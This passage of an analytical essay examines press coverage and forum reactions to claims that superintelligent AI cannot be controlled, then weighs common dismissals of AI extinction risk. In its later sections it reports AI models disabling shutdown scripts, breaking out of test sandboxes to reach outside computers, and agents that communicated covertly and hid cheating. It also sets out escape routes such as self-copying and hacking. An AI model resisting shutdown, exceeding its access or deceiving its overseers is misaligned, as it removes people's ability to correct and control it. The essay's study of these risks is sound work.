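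The correction had little effect on the story. ScienceAlert has published at least four versions of it. In the first, scientists "have just delivered their verdict". In the second, they delivered it "in January 2021". In the third, they delivered it "in 2021", but the study is still "the new paper" two paragraphs later. On 29 September 2022, twenty months after the paper came out, another website published *It will be impossible to control superintelligent AI*, a close retelling of the third version.

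The fourth version is dated 14 June 2023, when ChatGPT had made the subject topical again. Nield (2023), in *Calculations Suggest It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI*, added a mention of ChatGPT and three paragraphs about that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause. According to a note at the bottom, the update reflects "AI advances in 2023". The account of the proof is almost word for word the same as in 2021, and it includes neither CSER's reply nor Alfonseca's remark to Synced. In June 2026 somebody posted this version on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it got one point and no comments.

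Copying also blurred who had said what. Mind Matters' *Researchers* (2021) opens with a passage labelled "from the media release for a recent paper", but the passage is the first paragraph of ScienceAlert's article, including "Almost definitely not". Readers would have thought that the scientists' own institution had used the word "verdict", when a journalist had chosen it. The real release also overstated the result, but in different words. Mind Matters, which is sceptical of superintelligence, went on to ask whether it is possible at all.

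### Yampolskiy in the press

Reporters had less to add to Roman Yampolskiy's claims, which were already the strongest. In February 2024 the publisher Taylor & Francis announced a book by Yampolskiy on the limits of AI control. The announcement's headline made the modest claim that there is no proof that AI can be controlled, but in the text Yampolskiy warned of "an almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe". In this wording, the event, presumably the arrival of superintelligence, is almost guaranteed and the catastrophe is only a potential result, but a quick reader could think the catastrophe itself was almost guaranteed. Newspapers from the Independent to the tabloids covered the book, and they could take their most alarming sentence from the announcement.

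An opinion piece in Scientific American, written after the UK's AI safety summit of November 2023, claimed that "we now know there is no solution" to the control problem, citing a journal article by Yampolskiy. That article, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), is less sweeping in its abstract, which describes arguments and supporting evidence "indicating that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled". The opinion piece left out both "indicating" and "fully". It wasn't a news report, and its author was entitled to find the evidence conclusive. But "we now know" describes a settled result, and few readers would have guessed that the claim rested mainly on one researcher's survey.

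The column and its source also differ about what to do. The columnist argued that no current safety effort would make human-level AI safe. Berlinski, in *Is the AI control problem insoluble?*, quotes a passage in which Yampolskiy draws nearly the opposite lesson. Yampolskiy compares the limits on control to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Mathematicians did not give up mathematics because of those theorems, and he likewise sees the limits on control as a reason for more safety work. But Berlinski also quotes Yampolskiy's claim to have shown that the control problem "is not solvable", so the columnist did not invent the pessimism.

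A single article can also move from an accurate claim to an exaggerated one within a few paragraphs. OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment*, an opinion piece of November 2026, begins by saying accurately that a "universal safety checker" is provably impossible. Its author then says that Turing's argument can easily become "a proof that alignment is impossible", which is a much larger claim. The piece compares the problem to squaring the circle, but that comparison arguably weakens the larger claim. It is impossible to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle using a ruler and compass, but it is easy to get very close, or to do it with other tools. The author raises the objection that nobody has a proof for banking software either, and answers that a failure of AI could bring down many systems at once. That answer is about how bad a failure would be, and it doesn't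 depend on Turing's argument.

### Rice's theorem as news in 2026

In autumn 2026, the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reported in a Russian-language headline that scientists had proved safe AI to be impossible. The story, *8 квадриллионов лет на проверку* ("8 quadrillion years to check"), cites "a study published in Transactions of the American Mathematical Society" but gives no author, title or date. Rice published his theorem in that journal in 1953.

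The story mentions Rice's theorem and its date as background to the supposed new study. But the rest of what it says about proof is textbook material or general remarks about AI, with no other result that a mathematics journal might have published, so the "study" is most likely Rice's own paper. That paper cannot have been the only source, because the story also explains a quantum search algorithm from 1996 and discusses artificial intelligence, a term that did not exist when Rice's paper was published in 1953. The writer probably worked from a recent popular explainer that linked to Rice's paper, and mistook the paper for new research.

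The rest of the story is not much better. It says that even unlimited computing power could not overcome two limits, but the first is a shortage of time, which unlimited computing power would eliminate. Its example is a courier who must find the shortest route through a set of cities. The story says that trying all 2.4 quintillion orders for 20 cities would take 77 years, and that the fastest computer would need 8.4 quadrillion years for 30 cities. These times are right for a machine that tries a billion routes a second, but the fastest computers are much faster, and trying every route is one of the least efficient ways to solve the problem. A method from 1962 needs roughly a trillion steps for 30 cities, which would take about a quarter of an hour at a billion steps a second. In 2006 mathematicians found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points.

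The story's example for AI is six safety settings with ten values each, which makes a million combinations. The machine from the courier example would get through those in a thousandth of a second. The underlying point is sound, because an AI may meet far too many situations to test one by one, but these numbers don't show it.

The second limit is Rice's theorem, which the story gets roughly right. The story begins by saying that AI cannot be made "100 percent" predictable and safe, and ends by explaining that developers, like delivery companies, get good results without absolute guarantees. The headline leaves out the "100 percent". A near-identical text on another site, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически*, has a better headline because it claims mathematical proof only that "absolutely safe" AI is impossible. This version also presents the finding as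 research from the journal, with no sign that the research is 73 years old. The mistake of treating Rice's paper as a new study started with someone writing popular articles, not with a press office.

RBC-Ukraine had already cited the same mathematics twice that year. On 17 April, its article *AI uprising inevitable?* (2026) said research in the journal PNAS Nexus had reached the "sensational conclusion" that full control over superintelligence is logically impossible, based on Gödel's theorem and the halting problem. Even if full control is impossible, it doesn't follow that an uprising will happen.

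The other story was meant to calm people down. RBC-Ukraine's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence") draws on an article from Futura, a French popular science site, about why AI "will never surpass us". A repost, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026), is dated 7 September, the day before Jacob Coxon's resignation. The argument is that AI is a form of computation, that no computation can solve the halting problem, and that this refutes the idea of a "technological singularity", in which self-improving machines solve everything. But a machine could surpass people without solving every problem, and as far as anyone knows people can't solve the halting problem either.

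### A study that was supposed to rule out the danger

In August 2024 the University of Bath's press office made a more influential mistake, this time a reassuring one. It announced a study by saying that AI poses "no existential threat" to humanity because language models such as ChatGPT cannot learn independently or acquire new skills.

*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) examines emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have, although nobody trained them for it. Some researchers worried that if reasoning or planning could appear like this, dangerous abilities might too, without warning. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues suspected that many such abilities came from in-context learning, a more ordinary process in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Models with extra training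 in following instructions may do much the same without the examples.

To test this, the researchers gave models a range of tasks with no examples in the prompt, and compared models trained only to predict text with models also trained to follow instructions. Across more than 1,000 experiments, on models with up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), most of the supposedly emergent abilities disappeared in the models trained only to predict text. The researchers attributed the few that remained to memory and knowledge of grammar, and concluded that what had looked like new reasoning was a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic skill.

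That finding helps explain where those models got their abilities, but it could support the release's conclusion only if dangerous abilities had to appear by surprise in a model that was learning to predict text. Developers also train abilities deliberately, and a model that follows instructions well can do harm if it gets harmful instructions or pursues harmless ones in a harmful way. The experiments covered models that existed at the time, whereas the debate about existential risk is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. The headline referred to "AI" without mentioning language models.

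Iryna Gurevych, one of the study's leaders, contradicted the headline in the same release. She said the results did not mean AI was no threat at all, and recommended looking at other risks, such as fake news. But the headline had some support from Harish Tayyar Madabushi, who led the work at Bath. He said in the release that the fear of a model going off and doing something completely unexpected and dangerous was not valid.

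A month later OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by trial and error to work through problems step by step before answering. The following summer, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems written for that year's contest. These results don't refute the narrow finding, because the companies trained their models to reason rather than waiting for reasoning to emerge. But they do mean that the finding no longer justifies the reassurance in the press release, and so does the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

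## How did readers and forum users respond?

Nobody seems to have systematically studied how ordinary readers respond to control-impossibility results. Research on the wider subject is also limited. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey taken at a Harvard book talk that March. It notes that polls cover general opinion and other surveys cover experts, but that "comparatively little work" looks at how audiences respond to the arguments about AI existential risk.

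The comments people wrote under the stories and on forums are good evidence of which replies come readily to mind, but not of how many people would give each one.

### Comments on the control stories

The control stories drew very few comments. The science news site SciTechDaily ran the announcement of Roman Yampolskiy's book as *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), and two readers replied, both suggesting switching the machine off. One thought AI was dangerous mainly in the form of humanlike robots, since people can delete software that misbehaves. The other said the article had overlooked "the Almighty power button". Neither mentioned Yampolskiy's claim, quoted in the article, that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones.

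Users of Metaphysical Speculations, a small philosophy forum, read the halting-problem proof more closely after a member posted the abstract of the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues in January 2021. The thread has 35 views and two replies. The first person to reply called the argument a "weirdly convoluted restatement of the Halting problem", a blunt but roughly accurate description, and objected that it assumes no machine can go beyond ordinary computation. The second doubted that a machine containing every possible program could exist. CSER's researchers questioned a similar assumption six weeks later. Both forum users were responding to the paper's abstract, whereas most news readers saw only a journalist's summary, which gave them little of the proof to object to.

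Most links posted to Hacker News drop out of view before many people see them, so the lack of response there to Nield's version of the story isn't good evidence of indifference.

### An alarming story and a reassuring one

Slashdot, a long-running technology news site with a mostly technical readership, has much longer threads. Two of them allow a rough comparison, although neither is about the proof. *Can We Stop AI Outsmarting Humanity?* (2019) linked to a Guardian feature on Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety research, and drew 183 comments. *New Research Reveals AI Lacks Independent Learning, Poses No Existential Threat* (2024) linked to a report on the University of Bath study and drew 129.

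Slashdot hides low-rated comments by default, and the archived pages show 72 readable comments from the first thread and 89 from the second. The table sorts these by their main point. The sorting is rough because many comments make two points, and another reader would sort some of them differently.

| Main point | Alarming story, April 2019 | Reassuring study, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| This is not real intelligence, or obviously no threat | 15 | 27 |
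| Joking or fatalism | 18 | 15 |
| People are the real danger | 9 | 11 |
| The risk may be real, or the dismissals are too quick | 9 | 6 |
| Technical objection to the story's argument | 1 | 2 |
| Companies want attention or money | 1 | 2 |
| It is fiction | 1 | 0 |
| Unplug it | 1 | 0 |
| Side discussions and unclear remarks | 17 | 26 |

The belief that AI is only statistics shaped most of the response in both threads. Readers who held it rejected the alarming story in 2019 and accepted the reassuring one in 2024 without question. In the 2019 thread, a comment with the maximum score of 5 said that "AI has no I" and therefore couldn't outsmart anybody. In the 2024 thread, another comment with the maximum score said that anyone who understood transformers, the design behind today's language models, could have predicted the result.

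Readers and forum users paid little attention to the evidence in either case. The 2019 story described role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box. He says he talked three out of five human gatekeepers into letting him out, but none of the displayed comments discusses the experiments. No one in the 2024 thread mentioned in-context learning, the subject of the Bath study, though three people wondered why the research was needed.

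Some readers objected to the reassuring study. One said that language models are not "predictable", as the summary had called them, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Two others replied that the variation comes from a random number generator, which can be held fixed. Another reader had tried exam questions on an AI and reported that it failed every part that needed understanding. Someone replied with a link to news of a system that had just reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another commenter expected the research to be obsolete within a year.

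I wouldn't read much into the differences between the columns, because ChatGPT came out between the two threads, and one story was a magazine-style feature while the other reported a study. The comparison does suggest that a person's existing view of the technology mattered more than anything in the article. For example, *Story of Your Strife* (2021), a thread on the general discussion site MetaFilter, was about essays by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang on why computers won't make themselves smarter and why fear of AI is mostly fear of capitalism. One user agreed emphatically and added that they hadn't read the essays yet.

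### What the categories hide

The people who said that humans are the real danger were often quite worried about AI, so it would be a mistake to add up the rows and call the total "dismissive". They feared drones that recognise faces and carry explosives, mass layoffs, and managers who hand decisions to software that can't make them. One commenter rejected the idea of a machine with plans of its own but still expected a disaster. This person compared AI to a toy drinking bird, which won't cause a nuclear meltdown by itself but will if it replaces the reactor's safety inspector and taps the "Y" key.

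The single "unplug it" comment also took the risk seriously. The commenter wanted a law requiring that people be able to shut down any data centre by hand, without electronics, as a "last line of defence". By contrast, two SciTechDaily readers saw the off switch as a reason not to worry.

References to fiction are also hard to interpret. Many commenters in the two threads mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but only one used "science fiction" mainly as a reason to reject the risk. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, an October 2025 thread about people who don't mind if AI replaces humanity, one reader used Iain M. Banks's Culture novels to think about the question. In those novels, humans live alongside far superior machines that run everything.

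Jokes are the hardest to classify. At least four people in the 2024 thread joked that an AI had written the reassuring study to put everyone off guard. A version on MetaFilter, posted in reply to the user who hadn't read the essays, got 39 favourites. The joke could come from someone who finds the whole fear silly or someone who finds the reassurance a little too convenient. Jokes about AI risk aren't new. Slashdot's *The AI Anxiety*, from December 2015, has jokes about "superstupidity" and a saying from the 1970s about needing a computer to really foul things up.

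Votes are a poor measure of what forum users thought about AI risk, because witty comments score well. In a 2019 comment, one user observed that some people eat laundry detergent despite the warning labels, and concluded that a sponge could outsmart humanity. The comment received the top score and moderators labelled it "Insightful", but it is unclear whether they thought it contained an argument about AI.

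Some people commented more than once. One user wrote 6 of the displayed comments in 2019 and 11 in 2024, including about a third of those in the "not real intelligence" row in both years. Without this sceptic's comments, the most common serious reply would be a good deal less common. The count also leaves out readers who didn't comment.

### Longer arguments

Hacker News has an audience similar to Slashdot's, but some of its threads are very different. *Superintelligence–10 Years Later* (2024) looks back at Nick Bostrom's book, so it attracted people who already knew the subject. Of its first three dozen comments, around 15 explain or defend some part of the case for worry, and nobody proposes pulling the plug. One reader recalled Bostrom's comparison of people to a worm that has no idea of the human world above it. Another replied that the comparison was poor, since people would at least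 understand the systems an AI had taken over from them, and called anything beyond this "imaginary sci-fi".

A newcomer to that thread asked what a "safe" AI would look like, which the article hadn't explained. The first person to answer made the familiar point that money helps with almost any goal, and added that an AI told to surf well would never get tired and go home as a person does. Someone else suggested that an AI is safe if it doesn't cause human extinction. A third reader objected that an AI that kept a few humans suffering in a zoo would pass that test. By then the discussion had moved from whether to worry to what to worry about, which rarely happens in the Slashdot threads.

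One careful sceptical response was a long Hacker News comment in September 2026 answering Jacob Coxon's warning. The commenter said that people who fear AI doom are mostly well intentioned but suffer from "industrial illiteracy" and don't realise how hard it is to make anything in the physical world. The commenter used biological weapons as an example. In one randomised trial, access to language models did not significantly improve novices' performance on the core laboratory tasks from start to finish. In another study, 88 laboratories measured the fluorescence of the same engineered bacteria and got noticeably different readings. The commenter asked how an AI would learn from its failures if biology is that unpredictable, but conceded that the worst case could happen after a long and expensive process.

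It got two replies. One praised the author as one of the few grown-ups in the room. The other asked whether bioweapons were really the main threat, since an AI could attack critical infrastructure through its computers and destroying things is easier than making them. The second commenter found the gap in the argument, because the difficulty of laboratory work is weak evidence about attacks that need no laboratory.

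Threads also drift off topic. On 1 June 2026 a Hacker News user reposted *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a sceptical talk from 2016. The thread had 114 points and 28 comments after six hours. The talk mentions in passing that a cheetah might once have seemed the fastest thing possible, and the first comment was that no adult human is on record as having been killed by one. Later comments discussed Kenyans who chased down a cheetah, and then a race in Wales between runners and horses. One submission of the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* got 7 points and a review from a reader who found the book's chapters on language models shallow. Points depend heavily on timing and luck, so this difference is weak evidence that the site prefers sceptics, and a thread can score well even when the comments are about something other than AI.

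### Suspicion in September 2026

The charge that companies want attention barely appears in the two Slashdot threads, but it was widespread by September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. According to Axios, many people saw Evan Hubinger's reply, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares, as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

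This suspicion was already building in December 2025, when Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* linked to an essay arguing that such warnings help the owners of AI systems gather authority. The thread reached 183 comments, and a reply with the top score called the essay "pretty on point". In 2026 the people giving the warning now worked for the companies, so the question of motive was hard to avoid.

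But commenters disagreed about the motive. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), from the conservative American site Townhall, collected X posts suggesting that Coxon's resignation was a campaign to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Its evidence was that three well-known advocates had reposted the thread within 15 minutes, and that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI policy advocacy and has invested in Anthropic. Townhall acknowledged that this didn't necessarily disprove what Coxon said.

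The two theories are that Coxon was inflating Anthropic's value and that he was trying to restrict the industry. Coxon answered the first in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), saying that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. That is a good answer to the marketing charge, but it doesn't address the political one. On the political charge, Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* ("Now everyone knows him"), from Austria, reports that Coxon had revised the thread several times with a friend, asked about ten people to share it, and hoped it would go "a bit viral". This is ordinary preparation for an announcement, and it would explain the quick reposts without a well-funded operation.

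Others questioned Coxon's expertise. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The criticism has some basis, since Coxon had not worked on safety, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who does.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when so many earlier ones had not. Kleine Zeitung credits sharp wording that suited X's algorithm and support from Coxon's colleagues. It put the audience at 171 million people, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. View counts also don't show whether people were frightened, amused or scrolling past.

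### Studies of whole platforms

Larger studies are less easily skewed by one loud commenter, but they show less about what people meant. *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit* (Yang, Han and Diesner, 2025) covers 26 Reddit forums about AI from 2005 to early 2023. The study used software to group words that tend to occur together into topics, then examined how people discussed each topic. Some topics, such as self-driving cars, faded, while others, including "Civilization and AI", faded and came back. Discussion of most of the returning and newly emerging topics was more widespread, deeper or more controversial, whereas discussion of the fading ones was shallow and drew little dispute. That fits a subject people keep arguing about, but the keywords don't show which side they took. The data also end at about the time ChatGPT brought in a mass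 audience.

A more recent and relevant analysis, *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* (Brooks and Dupuis, 2025), used AI models to read far more than two people could. Brooks started from about 50 accounts on X, followed their connections, and gathered 400,000 posts from about 740 accounts. An AI model sorted the accounts into five camps. One expects superintelligence to kill everyone by default, while another, the "paradigm skeptics", thinks language models won't lead to human-level AI and that present harms deserve the attention. The other three favour safety institutions, faster scaling and open models respectively. Brooks also compared 19 essays on where AI is heading and found that the writers disagreed about, among other things, whether to fear a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of power. These findings describe insiders. The method started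 with people Brooks already considered worth reading, and it excluded organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers.

Dupuis compared posts on Bluesky and Truth Social, using the sites to represent the American left and right. The dataset held about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social. Dupuis used GPT-5 to extract about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each site, then compared 30 topics that both sites discussed. Bluesky users mostly treated AI as hype and ridiculed safety concerns. Truth Social users had more varied views, and some cited Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in good faith. Users of both sites distrusted technology billionaires and feared surveillance.

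Dupuis mistakenly wrote that 64% of Bluesky's claims about AI were "very negative", against 15% on Truth Social. A reader pointed out that the accompanying graph showed 64% of Bluesky's claims as *somewhat* negative and only 15% as very negative, and that Truth Social had a larger share of very negative claims. Dupuis welcomed the correction, called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory", and stood by the finding that Bluesky users had almost nothing good to say about AI. Dupuis had also warned that GPT-5 sometimes took jokes or sarcasm literally, which is a serious weakness on sites like Slashdot, where people joke a lot.

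If the broad picture is right, hostility to AI and worry about existential risk are separate attitudes, though they are easy to confuse. Bluesky's users were hostile to AI but dismissive of existential risk, and many of them thought the technology was too poor to pose such a risk.

Podcast guests, who have more time and usually more expertise, give some of the same reasons. In the podcast arguments that *Why They Disagree* extracted, two speakers attributed the fear of AI to fiction and culture, and one attributed it to male status anxiety. By contrast, six argued that complacency and denial are delaying safety work.

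### Following an argument without believing it

These comments record what people chose to say, and Claire Berlinski's account of interviewing Yampolskiy suggests they can leave out a lot. Berlinski had begun to suspect that the control problem couldn't be solved. She didn't trust her intuition, because five years earlier she would have called the language models of 2023 impossible, but she thought Yampolskiy's career working on the problem had earned him the right to be taken seriously. When he told her it was unsolvable, her heart sank.

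Yet the conversation stayed calm, she wrote, because "I just can't bring myself to believe in any of this, despite the evidence." It felt no more real to her than a seminar puzzle or a film. She blamed a cognitive bias and found that knowing about it didn't remove it. She told her readers that Yampolskiy might well be right and that they had to grasp the danger while there was still time to stop it.

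In a forum thread, Berlinski's response would count as agreement, but she felt more like the people who joked. Some of them may have followed the argument as far as she did.

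## How well do the common dismissals hold up?

Most comments in the forum threads are a sentence or two long, and a short comment can be a poor version of a good argument. Computer scientists and philosophers have defended views similar to each of the common dismissals, so it is fairer to judge a dismissal by its best version.

Six common dismissals matter most here: we could unplug the AI, the risk is science fiction, AI only does statistics and wants nothing, the risk is too far off to matter, the warnings are marketing, and belief in the risk is a kind of religion. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) listed about 35 objections in six groups, with "We can Always just Turn it Off" among the technical objections and "Too Far" among those about priorities.

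The list is useful but not neutral. Yampolskiy likens the more extreme sceptics to people who deny climate change, and appeals to a consensus among AI safety researchers, a group already inclined to agree. He concedes that the evidence on superintelligence is weaker than that on existing systems, because superintelligence doesn't exist and so can't be tested. A longer survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that they are all mistaken.

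The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover has four parts: somebody builds a machine far more capable than people, they do it before anyone knows how to make it safe, the machine pursues aims its makers didn't intend, and nobody can stop it. Refuting any one of these parts defeats the argument. Two of the six dismissals don't address any of the parts, because they are about the people who give the warning.

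| Dismissal | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| We could unplug it | People would notice the danger in time, and could and would stop it |
| It is science fiction | Nobody can build a machine far more capable than people |
| It only does statistics and wants nothing | Such a machine would not pursue harmful aims of its own |
| It is too far off to matter | There is enough time to deal with the problem later |
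| The warnings are marketing | The case depends on the word of people who profit from it |
| It is a kind of religion | The case depends on the shared faith of a group |

Experts who disagree about existential risk rarely disagree about whether extinction would be bad. *Why They Disagree* used language models to compare 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast and find the root disagreements, which don't just follow from other disagreements. About 40% of these were about what causes what, 26% about what will happen, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. The models had to infer unstated premises, and speakers left values unstated more often than facts, so the 11% may be too low. But an earlier project, in which opposing experts talked for months, also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

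### "We could unplug it"

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, responded to the idea of AI wiping out humanity by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, treat this as one version of the "checkpoints for intervention" argument.

The better versions of this dismissal rely on people acting before there is an emergency. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the economy and let it get hold of weapons of mass destruction. They could refuse at each step. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2023 Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued that a superintelligence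 would also have a reason to keep us alive, because it would depend on people for its energy and chips, much as we depend on plants for oxygen.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. A machine that plans better than people do would expect them to try to shut it down. It could copy itself to other computers beforehand, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage. It could also gain access to weapons by hacking, even if no one granted it.

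Much of this reply depends on defining superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything, including escaping. But a superintelligent system would still need electricity, and a large model can't run on just any computer. It needs many specialised chips, whose owners might notice the unauthorised use.

But recent incidents suggest they might not notice quickly. In four security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computers because a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light only in August. These incidents were limited, but Schmidt's argument depends on people noticing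 something far more serious while it is happening.

Researchers have also tested whether AI models allow themselves to be shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of simple problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions stated plainly that the shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that confusing instructions caused the behaviour, rather than a will to survive. The finding is reassuring about today's models, but only if people always write clear instructions.

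The most promising checkpoint comes before anyone builds a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to. OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra 6.1 shows that a company can stop at a checkpoint. But no leading laboratory paused in 2023, and the accord of September 2026 does not limit the pace of AI development.

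The argument shows that people will have chances to prevent a catastrophe, but not that they will take them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are about as worried as anyone, also recommend Pinker's "don't build one." It is a good policy, but it is reassuring only if somebody is carrying it out.

### "It is science fiction"

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI taking over the world was just science fiction, the Korean news site iNews24 reported. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at the French research institute Inria, uses the same phrase in an interview with the newspaper Libération (Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026).

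Jordan objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. He summarises Geoffrey Hinton's reasoning as a series of steps: we have worked out how the brain learns, we can reproduce that in silicon, we can make as many copies as we like, and pooling what the copies learn gives us explosive growth. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

LeCun, however, is trying to build machines with something like human intelligence. He told students in Paris that language models are not a viable path to it, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, works on "world models", which learn an internal picture of their surroundings and use it to predict what will happen next. If LeCun is right about language models, superintelligence will need a different design, which would delay it but not make it impossible.

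Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, gives a better reason for doubt. He says that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of ifs, and that the disaster doesn't happen if any of them fails. If a scenario has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario is about 33% likely. At 50% a step, it is about 3% likely.

But this arithmetic covers only one route to disaster. Yampolskiy stresses in his survey that there might be many, and if there are several, a failed step in one doesn't rule out the others. Even a 3% chance of human extinction would be very high. Shermer's point is good reason to doubt confident predictions of doom, but little reason to dismiss the risk.

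Jordan and LeCun also explain the hacks of 2026 without invoking rogue machines. Jordan calls them bad engineering. He says OpenAI ran rather stupid experiments that let agents do whatever they liked and encouraged them to, and that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test software.

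This explains Anthropic's cases fairly well. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they may have thought they were attacking practice targets. It explains the Hugging Face hack less well, because an insecure sandbox accounts for how OpenAI's agents got out, but not why they then attacked targets that nobody had given them. And if the leading companies can't contain today's models in a test environment, there is little reason to trust them with more capable ones.

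The label "science fiction" mainly describes where most people first encountered the idea. To refute the argument, a critic would need to give a reason why intelligence can't go far beyond the human level, and neither LeCun nor Jordan gives one in these interviews.

### "It only does statistics and wants nothing"

This dismissal makes one claim about ability and another about motives. The first, that a system trained to predict text can't reason and can only repeat or remix what people have written, is no longer credible. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, since 1859. "Statistics" may still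 describe how developers train these systems, but readers can infer little from it about what the systems can do. Even before the proof, LeCun had made an exception for mathematics and software when he said in Seoul that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up.

A system could solve every open problem in mathematics and still have no tendency to seek power, so the claim about AI motives needs a separate answer.

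LeCun thinks the urge to dominate comes from biology and doesn't come with intelligence, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* on the French site Developpez. People compete for status because they descend from animals that did, but engineers design AI and needn't give it that urge. In *Why They Disagree*, six of the optimists' chains of reasoning depend on this idea. The most common pessimistic story, in 14 chains from 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans.

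The usual reply is that a machine could seek power without an urge to dominate, because power helps with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A chess program, for example, will take your queen if that helps it win, without feeling any hostility.

This reply is sound but easy to overstate. It shows that power would be useful to a machine with a goal, but not that the machine would seek it. A chess program, for example, never tries to stop its opponent from unplugging it, because its goal concerns only the board. The danger requires a system that pursues goals in the wider world, over a long time, without enough respect for the limits people set. Whether training produces such a system depends on how it is engineered, not just on how intelligent it is.

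Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a different reason for confidence. In a 2024 interview with El País, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said she didn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Events have partly supported her, since today's language models are usually good at working out what people mean. Writers on AI risk used to compare an AI to a genie that grants wishes too literally, or to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

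However, an AI could understand a value without acting on it, just as a swindler understands what the victim wants. In the Hugging Face case, the agents disobeyed their instructions, communicated covertly through message boards and covered up their cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay sceptical of talk about doom. It is hard to explain all of that as misunderstanding. The essay finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, let alone self-aware.

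Many critics also take the idea that machines want nothing to mean that people are the real danger. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. Critics who make it say that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, gullible, greedy or malicious. They add that we already have good reasons to deal with those failings, and that doing so would also reduce the risk from AI. They therefore see little need to spend much on scenarios of machines taking over.

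Swoboda and colleagues find two weak points. The first is the claim that disaster requires human frailty. Research groups could each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender can answer that combining the results without enough thought is itself a human failing. But if every technological accident counts as human frailty, "fix human frailty" means little more than "prevent accidents". The second weak point is the conclusion that takeover scenarios need little attention. Knowing which failings matter most requires studying how a disaster might happen, including how a machine might get out of control.

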